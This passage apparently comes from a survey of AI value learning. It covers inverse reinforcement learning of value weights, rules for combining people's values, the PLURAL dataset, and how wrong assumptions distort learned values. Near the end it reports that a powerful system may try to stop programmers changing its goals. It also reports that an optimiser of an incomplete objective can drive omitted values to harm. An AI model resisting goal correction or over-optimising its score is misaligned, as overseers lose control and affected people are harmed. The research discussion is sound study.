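Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as two separate learning problems. They start from a fixed list of value labels. Each value v has an alignment function A_v, which scores how well an option e serves that value. Together, these functions are the "grounding" of the values. A person's value system is the usual weighted sum of these scores, with no negative weights.

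In the running example, a driver cares about efficiency, with a weight of 2, and sustainability, with a weight of 1. A short route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so she takes the motorway, although it is slower and she cares more about speed. The weights also depend on the units. If the sustainability scores used a unit of fuel twice as large, they would halve, and the totals would become −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the motorway. A learner that kept the same weights would then send her through the city.

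The first algorithm learns the meanings. Experts compare pairs of journeys on one value at a time and grade how much better one is than the other:

y = e^(A_v(τ)) / (e^(A_v(τ)) + e^(A_v(τ′)))

Here τ and τ′ are the two journeys. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but y now measures the strength of a comparison, not the probability of a choice. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these grades. The strength matters because the second algorithm will add the scores together, and the fact that one route is greener isn't enough to determine whether the difference is worth ten minutes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits the grades perfectly, and a chain of comparisons links all the journeys, its scores for those journeys are correct up to a constant, which doesn't affect any ranking.

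The second algorithm learns one person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. It guesses the weights, predicts how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares the predictions with how often the person actually does. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

They tested both algorithms in two simulated worlds. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many people as possible whatever the risk). In Roadworld, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network.

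| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Professionalism, proximity | Sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Graded comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy of learned meanings, with the true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy of learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Largest error in a learned weight | 0.002 | About 0.22 |

Accuracy is how often the learner correctly predicts which of two random journeys or action sequences a person with given weights would prefer.

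The errors in Roadworld come from a correlation between efficiency and sustainability, since roads that save time also tend to save fuel. One simulated driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The algorithm estimated them as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, and still reproduced her routes exactly. The mistake would matter if the roads changed to include a slow route that used very little fuel. The estimated weights would trade one unit of lost time for about three units of saved fuel, while the driver wouldn't accept any delay to save fuel.

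These results come from simulations, with no human choices or grades. The simulated people chose by the same weighted sum that the learner assumes, and the second algorithm had access to their complete decision rules, whereas a real system would have only a sample of behaviour. Ten thousand graded comparisons is also a lot to ask of experts, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating the grades from simple ratings. They have tested a similar method on real data, but only for single choices.

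They also assume that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value, but recognise that this can fail. Their example is fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Suppose a flatmate pays most of the rent and does few of the chores. If the learner's fairness score measures equal work, the learner will infer that fairness matters little to him, even though he thinks the arrangement is fair.

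A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), lets individual meanings differ but looks for one social meaning close to all of them. It then sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights. It measures how well the social meaning fits by coherence, which is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which a person disagrees with that meaning. High coherence can hide a minority. If one person in ten has an idea of fairness unrelated to everyone else's, that person will disagree with the social meaning on about half the comparisons, and coherence will still be 0.95. A designer should therefore look at the people with the worst fit as well as the average. If those people agree with one another, the label probably covers two values, and the designer can split it,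 as Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality.

### Freedom, safety and the rule for combining them

Suppose the meanings are settled and the weights are known. One person cares only about freedom and another only about safety, and together they must choose one of three options. The options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on freedom and safety. Since each person cares about only one value, these scores are also their personal rewards. The last column of the table adds a fourth option, which scores (9, 3).

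| Rule | Scores of the three options | Choice | Choice with (9, 3) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One averaged set of weights | 5, 5, 4 | Tie between the extremes | (9, 3), which scores 6 |
| Separate weights for each person | Each person's own scores | (10, 0) for one, (0, 10) for the other | The same |
| At least 4 on each value, then the highest average | Only (4, 4) qualifies | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
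| Best worst case | 0, 0, 4 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Product of gains | 0, 0, 16 | (4, 4) | (9, 3), which scores 27 |

The compromise, (4, 4), loses whatever weights the average uses. With a weight of w on freedom and 1 − w on safety, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, and one of the first two is always at least 5.

Separate weights avoid the conflict when each person can have a different outcome, as when two people ask a chatbot for holiday ideas. But a town curfew applies to every resident, so separate weights can't resolve a disagreement about whether to have one.

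A minimum level protects each value, but the result depends on where the minimum is set. With a minimum of 3, (9, 3) would win, but no option would qualify if the minimum were 5.

The best-worst-case rule protects whoever does worst, however much the others lose. It would choose (4, 4) over (100, 3.9). It also requires that the two people's scores be on the same scale. If the second person's scores were all twice as large, (4, 4) and (9, 3) would become (4, 8) and (9, 6), and the rule would switch to the latter. The product rule would still make the same choice, because doubling one person's scores doubles every product. But it multiplies each person's gain over what they would have without an agreement, which is set to 0 in the table. If the safety lover could get 2.5 on her own, the products for (4, 4) and (9, 3) would be 6 and 4.5, and the compromise would win. Someone with a better alternative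 gets a better deal, as in the bargaining game behind Curry's account of fairness.

One objection to the compromise, which gives each person 4, is that tossing a coin between the extremes would give each 5 on average. The best-worst-case and product rules would also favor the coin toss if they were applied to average rewards. The coin toss amounts to random dictatorship, where the group follows one member chosen at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport her preferences. Taking turns seems fair when a decision comes up every week, but when it comes up only once, the loser of the toss gets nothing, and someone has to judge whether an equal chance makes up for that.

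Researchers have begun to build these rules into training. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), in 2024 Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward for each party, then trained one policy to maximise the sum of the rewards, their product or the reward of the worst-off party. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) supports such methods because they make the combining rule more explicit, but notes that some of the links to social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, are still unsettled.

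### The rule hidden in pooled training

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model also use a combining rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward, the model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In a large group, ranking by Borda score tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

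Borda scores measure how often people prefer an option, but not how strongly. If the freedom lover and the safety lover always pick what they prefer, the first three options tie, each winning half of its comparisons. They would tie whether the compromise were worth 9 or 1 to each person.

The scores also depend on which other options are available. Suppose we add a reworded copy of the freedom option that both people like slightly less than the original. The original then ranks first because of the paraphrase, winning four of its six comparisons while safety and the compromise win three each. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. Even a small gap in reward can matter, because later training may shift a lot of probability towards the higher-scoring answer.

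No theory of human values can settle which of these rules to use, because even if Schwartz's questionnaire measured both people perfectly, every rule in the table would start from the same measurements. His centred scores don't even establish that 10 for one person is worth as much as 10 for the other, since they compare each person's values only with that person's other values. Whether to maximise the total, protect the worst-off or reward proportional gains is an ethical choice, which a designer still makes by leaving it to the training software.

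### What a shared list reveals and hides

A shared list at least lets people see what they are choosing between. The driver can see that taking the motorway lowers her efficiency score by 0.3 and raises her sustainability score by 0.8, and she can object to either number. Halpern and colleagues complain that a pooled reward model settles such trade-offs while obscuring how. As seen with the hierarchical models, a shared list also lets a system use what it learned from one person to understand the next.

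It can also make different theories comparable. In VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues combined Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, rights and duties in a single space, grouped similar texts from all four, and summarised the groups as 274 shared reference points, such as helping others or restricting individual freedom. A text labelled under one theory then has a position relative to texts labelled under another.

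To build this space, Kim and colleagues had a panel of seven language models sort each text into a theory's categories. If most of the models labeled a text neutral, it got no further label. When forming the reference points, the researchers also removed groups with too few texts. Both steps are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they would also remove a value that few texts express or that none of the four theories includes. Kim and colleagues did extend the method to Buddhist values and to texts in Chinese, Korean and Arabic.

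A system can also record a value under the wrong name. Suppose a family refuses to sell a field because their dead are buried there. The system might record the refusal as a high weight on tradition, then recommend selling once the price is high enough to outweigh it. The family may not think of the field as having a price at all, and a weighted sum cannot represent that.

### Whose values are in the data

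Existing datasets of people's preferences cover the world unevenly. PRISM, for example, includes only nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil. To widen coverage, *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which has answers from 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries.

The first release from Agarwal and colleagues uses 100 people from each of 20 countries. For each person and each group of related survey questions, a language model writes five situations in which someone asks an AI for advice. For each situation, it writes one piece of advice that fits the person's survey answers and one that goes against them, and a second step expands both. They give the total as roughly 500,000 comparisons, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups of questions and five situations gives 410,000. The survey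 answers are human, but nobody in the survey saw the situations or chose between the pieces of advice. In a manual check of 50 comparisons, 98% were faithful to the person's answers. The failures they noticed in the data included a reference to a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They then trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and compared its answers with each country's scores on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a survey of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Evaluators in three countries also judged which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. The estimated probability of choosing the PLURAL model's answer over the untrained model's was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Evaluators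 saw the questions on which the two models differed most, so the advantage in ordinary use is probably smaller.

The five trained models remained much more alike than the five countries. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles. Training directly on the preferred answers raised this to as much as 30%, so the training method causes at least part of the loss.

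Several groups are missing from the data or barely present:

- The 20 countries include no Arab country, and Zimbabwe is the only one in Africa.
- The samples match each country's population by sex, age and education, but not by religion or ethnicity. If people were drawn at random, a minority that makes up 1% of a country would have a 37% chance of not appearing among the 100 at all.
- All the situations and answers are in English, so values that are hard to express in English may lose some of their meaning.

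Agarwal and colleagues also removed 18 of the survey's 59 groups of questions because they aren't about how people ought to act. These include questions about belief in God, religious attendance and whether elections are fair. Removing them makes sense if the goal is to collect advice, but it discards many of the reasons behind the advice. For example, the data could include a woman's view that children should learn religious faith but not her belief in God. By de Font-Reaulx's account, a learner needs such beliefs to predict what she would want in a new situation.

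### Personal profiles and common limits

Even a perfect national average would be wrong about many of the people it covers. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony and unity, but that individual expression mattered more to them. An assistant that assumed this evaluator put harmony first because they were Japanese would be stereotyping. The evaluators also said which answers matched their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues don't report those results because the sample was too small to estimate a population's values.

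This is the best argument for personal profiles, such as those Poole and Jahanbakhsh built from questionnaires. It is strongest when the person who gets the advice also lives with the results.

The case for following a person's value profile is weaker when other people bear the consequences. If a survey respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to jobs than women, PLURAL includes advice defending that view. Agarwal and colleagues did this deliberately, and leave it to others to decide how to handle controversial values. If a manager who thinks men have more right to jobs asks his AI assistant to shortlist applicants, following his profile would serve him at the expense of the women who applied, whose profiles the assistant never sees.

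*Position* (2026) argues that developers should put a "non-negotiable objective floor" first, and accepts that this would rule out a great many actual human preferences. It also acknowledges that leading proposals for pluralism already recognise the need for constraints. Someone still has to decide where the floor is. If a few companies write it, they could impose their own culture's values on everyone else, which is the problem pluralistic alignment was meant to solve.

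Some limits may already be in place without anyone having agreed to them. On average, training on PLURAL hardly changed the models' answers about gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety norms already built into the models may be one reason.

A floor is a hard constraint, so no amount of data about users will correct a mistake in it. That is a good reason to limit it to serious harm to other people and leave the rest to personal profiles. In the manager's case, the assistant would have to ignore sex when ranking the applicants, but his profile could still shape its advice on whether he should apply for a promotion.

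## What happens when the assumed dimensions are wrong

A designer who builds a theory of human values into a learner can make four kinds of mistakes, each affecting a different part of the model.

| Error | Part of the model | Example of a wrong assumption | Does more data of the same kind correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing dimension | φ | People want comfort, and independence isn't on the list | No |
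| A false relation between dimensions | Σ | Nobody who wants power cares about strangers | Only if the prior is soft |
| A wrong weight | μ | Old people care little about novelty | Usually |
| A wrong account of human mistakes | The likelihood | People choose badly only through random slips | Often not, and the learner may become surer of a wrong answer |

### A missing dimension

The assistant that tracked only comfort and thrift inferred the wrong reason for a woman's tea drinking, but it still brought her tea. A missing dimension does more harm when the system can make large changes to someone's life. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes and a person who wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. The designer gives the system a score that includes only some of the attributes,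 and the system raises that score as far as the resources allow.

The system can always gain a little more of a listed attribute by giving up some of an omitted one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's true utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
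- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Suppose an assistant looks after an old man who values comfort (c) and independence (i), and each extra unit of either is worth half as much to him as the one before. His true score is 2 − 2^(−c) − 2^(−i), and limited resources mean that c + i ≤ 4. The assistant uses the score 1 − 2^(−c), which is exactly correct for comfort but omits independence.

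| Comfort | Independence | The assistant's score | The man's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.98 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.996 | −14.00 |

Negative independence might mean locked doors and sedatives. The last two units of comfort raise the assistant's score by about 0.01 and lower the man's true score by 12. If his independence could not fall below 0, he would end up at 0.94, which is worse than where he started but not catastrophic. If his true score were c + i, every trade would leave him equally well off, so the first condition would fail and harm would no longer be guaranteed.

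Better estimates of the listed weights would not help him, because the assistant already has those weights right. The outcome depends on how far the assistant can push, and a chatbot that suggests dinner can't push nearly as far as the bottom row of the table assumes.

Tests may also miss the problem, because optimising an incomplete score can do good at first. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100, so the best sum of the amounts is 20, with 5 of each. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and its ranking system maximises only revenue and quality. The sum rises for a while and then falls, ending at about 14, with 7.1 each of revenue and quality and none of the others.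 The loss stops there because the amounts are squared, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would leave less room for revenue and quality. The theorem instead assumes that cutting an attribute always frees resources, so the loss has no such stopping point.

### A false relation between dimensions

The cosine prior, based on Schwartz's circle of basic values, treats power and universalism as near opposites. Suppose a man scores +1 on both, perhaps because he wants high office in order to protect forests. The noise variance of each answer is 0.1. The learner's estimate for any value k is then

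E[w_k] = (cos a + cos b) / (1 + 0.1 + cos 160°)

where a and b are the angles from k to power and to universalism. For power itself this gives 0.06/0.16, or 0.38, and universalism gets the same. For conformity with tradition, which is 80 degrees from both, it gives 0.35/0.16, or 2.17. The learner has invented a very conformist man without asking him a single question about conformity, and it is more than 99% sure that he is more conformist than average.

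The prior produces a falsely high estimate for conformity because every profile it allows is a single wave around the circle. The only wave that rises at both power and universalism peaks midway between them, at conformity and tradition. That peak has to be tall for the wave to be noticeably above zero at power and universalism, which are each 80 degrees away. More answers about those two values make the error worse. As the noise approaches zero, the estimates for power and universalism approach the correct +1, while the estimate for conformity rises to 5.76.

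The designer can soften the prior by adding an independent variance of 0.5 to each value. The table compares the original and softened priors after the man's two answers, and again after he also scores 0 on conformity with tradition, with the same noise.

| Estimate | Cosine prior | With independent variance |
|---|---|---|
| Power and universalism, after two answers | 0.38 each | 0.85 each |
| Conformity with tradition, after two answers | 2.17 | 0.53 |
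| Power and universalism, after the third answer | 0.05 each | 0.84 each |
| Conformity with tradition, after the third answer | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With the original prior, an honest answer about conformity erases most of what the learner had right about power and universalism. Even unlimited answers about all three values would not fix this, because the best wave still gives only 0.06 each for power and universalism. The prior acts as a hard constraint because it gives zero probability to every profile that isn't a single wave, including this man's. The independent variance removes that constraint, so enough answers will lead the learner to the right profile.

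### A wrong weight, and two competing theories

A wrong typical weight is the mildest of the four errors. Suppose a woman's weight on novelty is 2 units above what the designer assumed was typical. If the weights have a variance of 1 and each answer has a noise variance of 0.5, the error left after n answers is 2/(1 + 2n) on average. That is 0.67 after one answer and less than 0.1 after ten. But if the designer was overconfident and set the variance of the weights to 0.01, the error is still 1.67 after ten answers and 0.67 after a hundred.

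The same arithmetic applies to whole theories. Suppose a designer gives theory A odds of 9 to 1 over theory B, and each batch of people's judgements is three times as probable under B as under A. The odds are even after two batches and 9 to 1 in favour of B after four. This calculation assumes that the batches are independent. If all four share one badly worded question, they provide closer to one batch's worth of evidence than four.

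Data fail to correct the prior in two cases. First, if the prior gives a theory zero probability, no evidence can raise it, as with any hard constraint. Second, if two theories predict the same behaviour, data can't change their relative odds. Suppose a designer gives 90% probability to theory A, that patients follow medical advice because they value health, and 10% to theory B, that they follow it because they respect authority. The theories make different predictions about a doctor who recommends something harmful, but the same predictions about ordinary appointments. After a million ordinary appointments, the system would still be 90% confident in A, and its users might mistake the designer's initial guess for something the system learned from data.

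A different kind of data can sometimes distinguish between such theories. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two options cannot identify the types of people in a mixed group, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Suppose half of a town ranks three plans ABC and the other half ranks them CBA. If each resident compares only one pair, the choices for every pair split evenly, as they would in a town divided between BAC and CAB. Rankings of all three plans would distinguish the towns, because everyone in the first ranks B second and no one in the other does.

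The odds also don't show whether either theory is true. If both are wrong, a learner that considers only those two will usually become certain of whichever predicts better.

### A wrong account of human mistakes

Even with a perfect list of values, a designer can misdescribe how people's values lead to their choices. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which of these errors a learner with unlimited data can tolerate.

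A learner that assumes people always choose optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. If the learner only needs to find the best behaviour, people may depart from the model in almost any way, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But an assistant needs to rank all possible behaviour when the best option is unavailable, and for that the learner can safely be wrong only about the rationality factor α.

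Getting α wrong has mild effects because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it only rescales the reward. The loss grows roughly with the square of the mismatch. But rescaling does matter when a system adds up several people's rewards. Suppose the learner assumes α = 1 for everyone, but Ann chooses more consistently, with α = 2. Her preferences will look twice as strong as they are, so the system will side with her in some disputes where the other people's preferences are stronger.

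Mistakes about time are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the gap between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all behaviour identically) to 1 (they rank it in opposite ways). They prove that the gap can reach 0.5 if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future or about what actions lead to.

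The reason is that the learner cannot rule out the first section's fee for entering a room and matching charge for leaving it, since the two cancel at the discount factor it assumes. If the fee is worth a million units and the learner assumes a factor of 0.950 when the true one is 0.951, the two fail to cancel by about 1,000 units per visit, which outweighs any preference for tea.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for the Boltzmann model and other continuous models, a tiny change in behaviour can produce a large error. Someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time appears to prefer tea slightly, but a bias that lowers this to 49.9% reverses the inferred preference. This is harmless if the person hardly cares, but people may also choose almost at random between pension plans they don't understand, even though the difference matters a great deal to them.

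Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too have a worst case, in which a person behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and the learner still gets the reward badly wrong. To construct it, they distort the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their main theorem gives a limit on the average error:

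average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the assumed model of behaviour is from the true one, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to the reward. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Halving D halves that limit, so a more accurate model of human behaviour gives a tighter guarantee.

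Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where a simulated person walks towards a goal of unknown value, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The team also recorded ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation, its error in estimating the pad's position shrank, with no sudden failures.

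Each experiment had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. Skalse and Abate object that the first assumption usually fails and that Hong and colleagues leave the second mostly unexamined. The second assumption is demanding. A single choice between tea and coffee violates it once the drinks have two or more value dimensions, because different mixtures of weights predict that choice equally well. Hong and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition would be enough.

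The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate search a huge space of reward functions for the worst case, while Hong and colleagues study the average case with a few parameters. A short list of value dimensions brings a learner closer to the setting Hong and colleagues study, because a sensible list rules out rewards such as a million-unit penalty for entering a room. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of their negative results, provided that the restricted set still contains the true reward. A structured prior can therefore reduce the damage from a wrong account of human mistakes, but it also increases the risk that a value dimension is missing.

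In simulations that included driving, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming Boltzmann noise when people had some other bias made inference much worse. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount often did far better, so it may be enough to know that someone is short-sighted without knowing how short-sighted. A learner can also be wrong about which options a person has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this can be catastrophic in some cases. In a milder case, an assistant that doesn't know the coffee has run out might conclude that its owner no longer likes coffee.

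People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film service whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the service can assume only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn her favourite genre by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes the other genres, because someone who now watches only thrillers gives no sign of whether she finds comedies tolerable or unbearable. The service can learn this if her choices converge to the Boltzmann model, because she then keeps choosing comedies occasionally, at a rate that reflects how much she likes them. The weights in a value profile depend on how much a person likes each option, so the Boltzmann assumption matters more for a value learner than for a service that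 only has to pick a film.

The Boltzmann model for two options, which machine learning researchers call the Bradley–Terry model, also assumes that each option has a single score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case where this fails, because people's preferences among four answers form a cycle that no set of scores can fit. Measured in log-odds, the preferences lean towards one pair of answers, but the fitted scores lean towards the other pair. The example depends on using log-odds, because the first pair loses slightly, with about 48%, if one counts wins instead.

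### How a theory can produce its own evidence

A wrong prior burdens some people more than others. Under the generous prior above, someone whose weight is half a unit from the assumed average has to give two answers before the learner's error falls to 0.1, while someone two units away has to give ten. The theories in question mostly come from surveys of students and people educated enough to fill in an online form. So the people who would have to correct the system most often are likely to be those the researchers never surveyed.

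A description can also turn into a recommendation without anyone intending it. An assistant that knows little about a user treats her as average, and if it tells her that her weight on tradition is "low", she may take this as criticism. Psychologists usually attach warnings to their categories. Sarma and colleagues call their division of human values into mammalian, cognitive and cultural parts "simply one possible framing", but a programmer who turns those parts into three variables is unlikely to include that warning.

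The system's own behaviour can make a wrong theory look right. Suppose half of old people would choose a safer home and half a more independent one, but the theory predicts that 60% would choose safety. An assistant that relies on the theory presents the safer home as the default. If 20% of people accept any default and the rest choose what they want, the share who choose safety is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, as predicted. If the theory had predicted 40%, the assistant would have made independence the default, and 40% would have chosen safety. Collecting more data in the same way would only make the wrong figure more precise. Offering each default to a random half of the people would reveal the even split, though some would end up with a home they didn't want.

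Categories can shape judgements even earlier. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference data are judgements that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, so they are not ground truth as answers to mathematical problems are. If people are instructed to rate texts for loyalty, they will produce data about loyalty, even if they objected to something else. Researchers already use language models to write large numbers of texts that express Schwartz's values or answer questions from the World Values Survey. Later models that learn from those texts should detect the same categories more easily. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this effect is.

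### Safeguards and their costs

A learner can keep several theories and weight their predictions by how probable each theory is. Suppose theory A has a probability of 90% and predicts that an action will gain a user 1 unit, while theory B has a probability of 10% and predicts a loss of 20. The expected result is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so the system doesn't take the action, even though it probably would have helped. The method requires all the theories to measure gains and losses on a common scale, and it gives too much influence to theories with extreme predictions. A theory with a probability of 1% that predicts a loss of 1,000 would block almost any action. The theories may also share a flaw, such as having been tested mainly in English.

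**Leaving room for what the theory doesn't explain.** A designer can add a term to the weighted sum:

R_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik φ_k(x) + ε_i(x)

The remainder, ε, covers whatever person i cares about that isn't on the list. The independent variance in the cosine prior played a similar role for relations between values. This flexibility slows learning about ordinary people. With a noise variance of 0.5, one answer of +1 for power lowered the estimate for universalism to −0.63 under the original cosine prior, but would lower it only to −0.47 with the independent variance. A flexible remainder can also lead the model to treat mistakes as values. If a man keeps gambling although he wants to stop, the model may infer that he likes gambling.

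Asking people for their reasons would help here. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which answer someone preferred, but not which dimension decided it or how much each one counted. If many people with a large remainder mention the graves of their ancestors, the designer knows what to add to the list. But people don't always know their own reasons, and explaining them takes time.

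**Raising an alarm when the fit is poor.** Under the original cosine prior, a person's scores on power and universalism should nearly cancel, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 for their sum. The man who scored +1 on both has a sum of 2, which is 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Fewer than one person in 2,000 should have a sum that extreme. The system could detect this and ask him more questions before acting. But an alarm set to go off once in 1,000 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms among a million people who fit the theory perfectly. It would also miss errors that fit the data well. The assistant that thinks a woman drinks tea for comfort predicts her behaviour perfectly, so the alarm would not catch its mistake before it books her holiday.

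**The people affected could revise the list.** The old man, for example, could change the assistant's instructions as his situation changes. If he starts with 1 unit of comfort and 3 of independence, extra comfort matters more to him than extra independence, and a list that includes only comfort raises his true score from 1.375 to 1.5. Once he has 2 units of each, he should stop the assistant or change the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revision can guarantee improvement if the list always includes the attributes that currently matter most, the system wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the system might be wasteful, only switching it off at once guarantees against a loss. They also consider a system that keeps every omitted attribute constant, so that gains on the list are real gains, but its designer would have to know what the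 list leaves out.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares specifying an AI's values to writing a contract. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, so the parties leave gaps, expecting a third party with better information, such as a court, to fill them later. A court hears both sides, but perhaps only people with the time and confidence to complain will revise an AI's list of value dimensions. Revision also requires a system that accepts it. Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to refine their normative assumptions by trial and error, and warn that a system that becomes powerful before they finish may try to stop them from changing its goals.

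### Having no theory is also an assumption

A designer who responds to these risks by dropping theories of human nature and training only on people's choices is still making assumptions, as defenders of a structured prior can point out. Ordinary preference training contains a model of choice and a rule for combining people's interests. Direct preference optimisation needs no separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that it still has no theory of whose preferences count. Gorman and Armstrong add that programmers may build in normative assumptions without noticing, for example when they correct "obvious errors" or label data in ways that seem obvious to them.

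A learner with no assumptions would be worse still. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that if a system knows nothing about how a person's reward relates to her behaviour, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

But the reply doesn't show that all assumptions are equally risky. A learner with 100 broad features and a weak prior also makes assumptions, but it can represent the man who wants both power and universalism, which the cosine prior cannot do. A designer can keep an explicit theory open to objection by publishing its dimensions and using them as a soft prior that doesn't force anyone's values to fit. Whether the theory deserves extra weight depends on how well it predicts people compared with learned and random dimensions.
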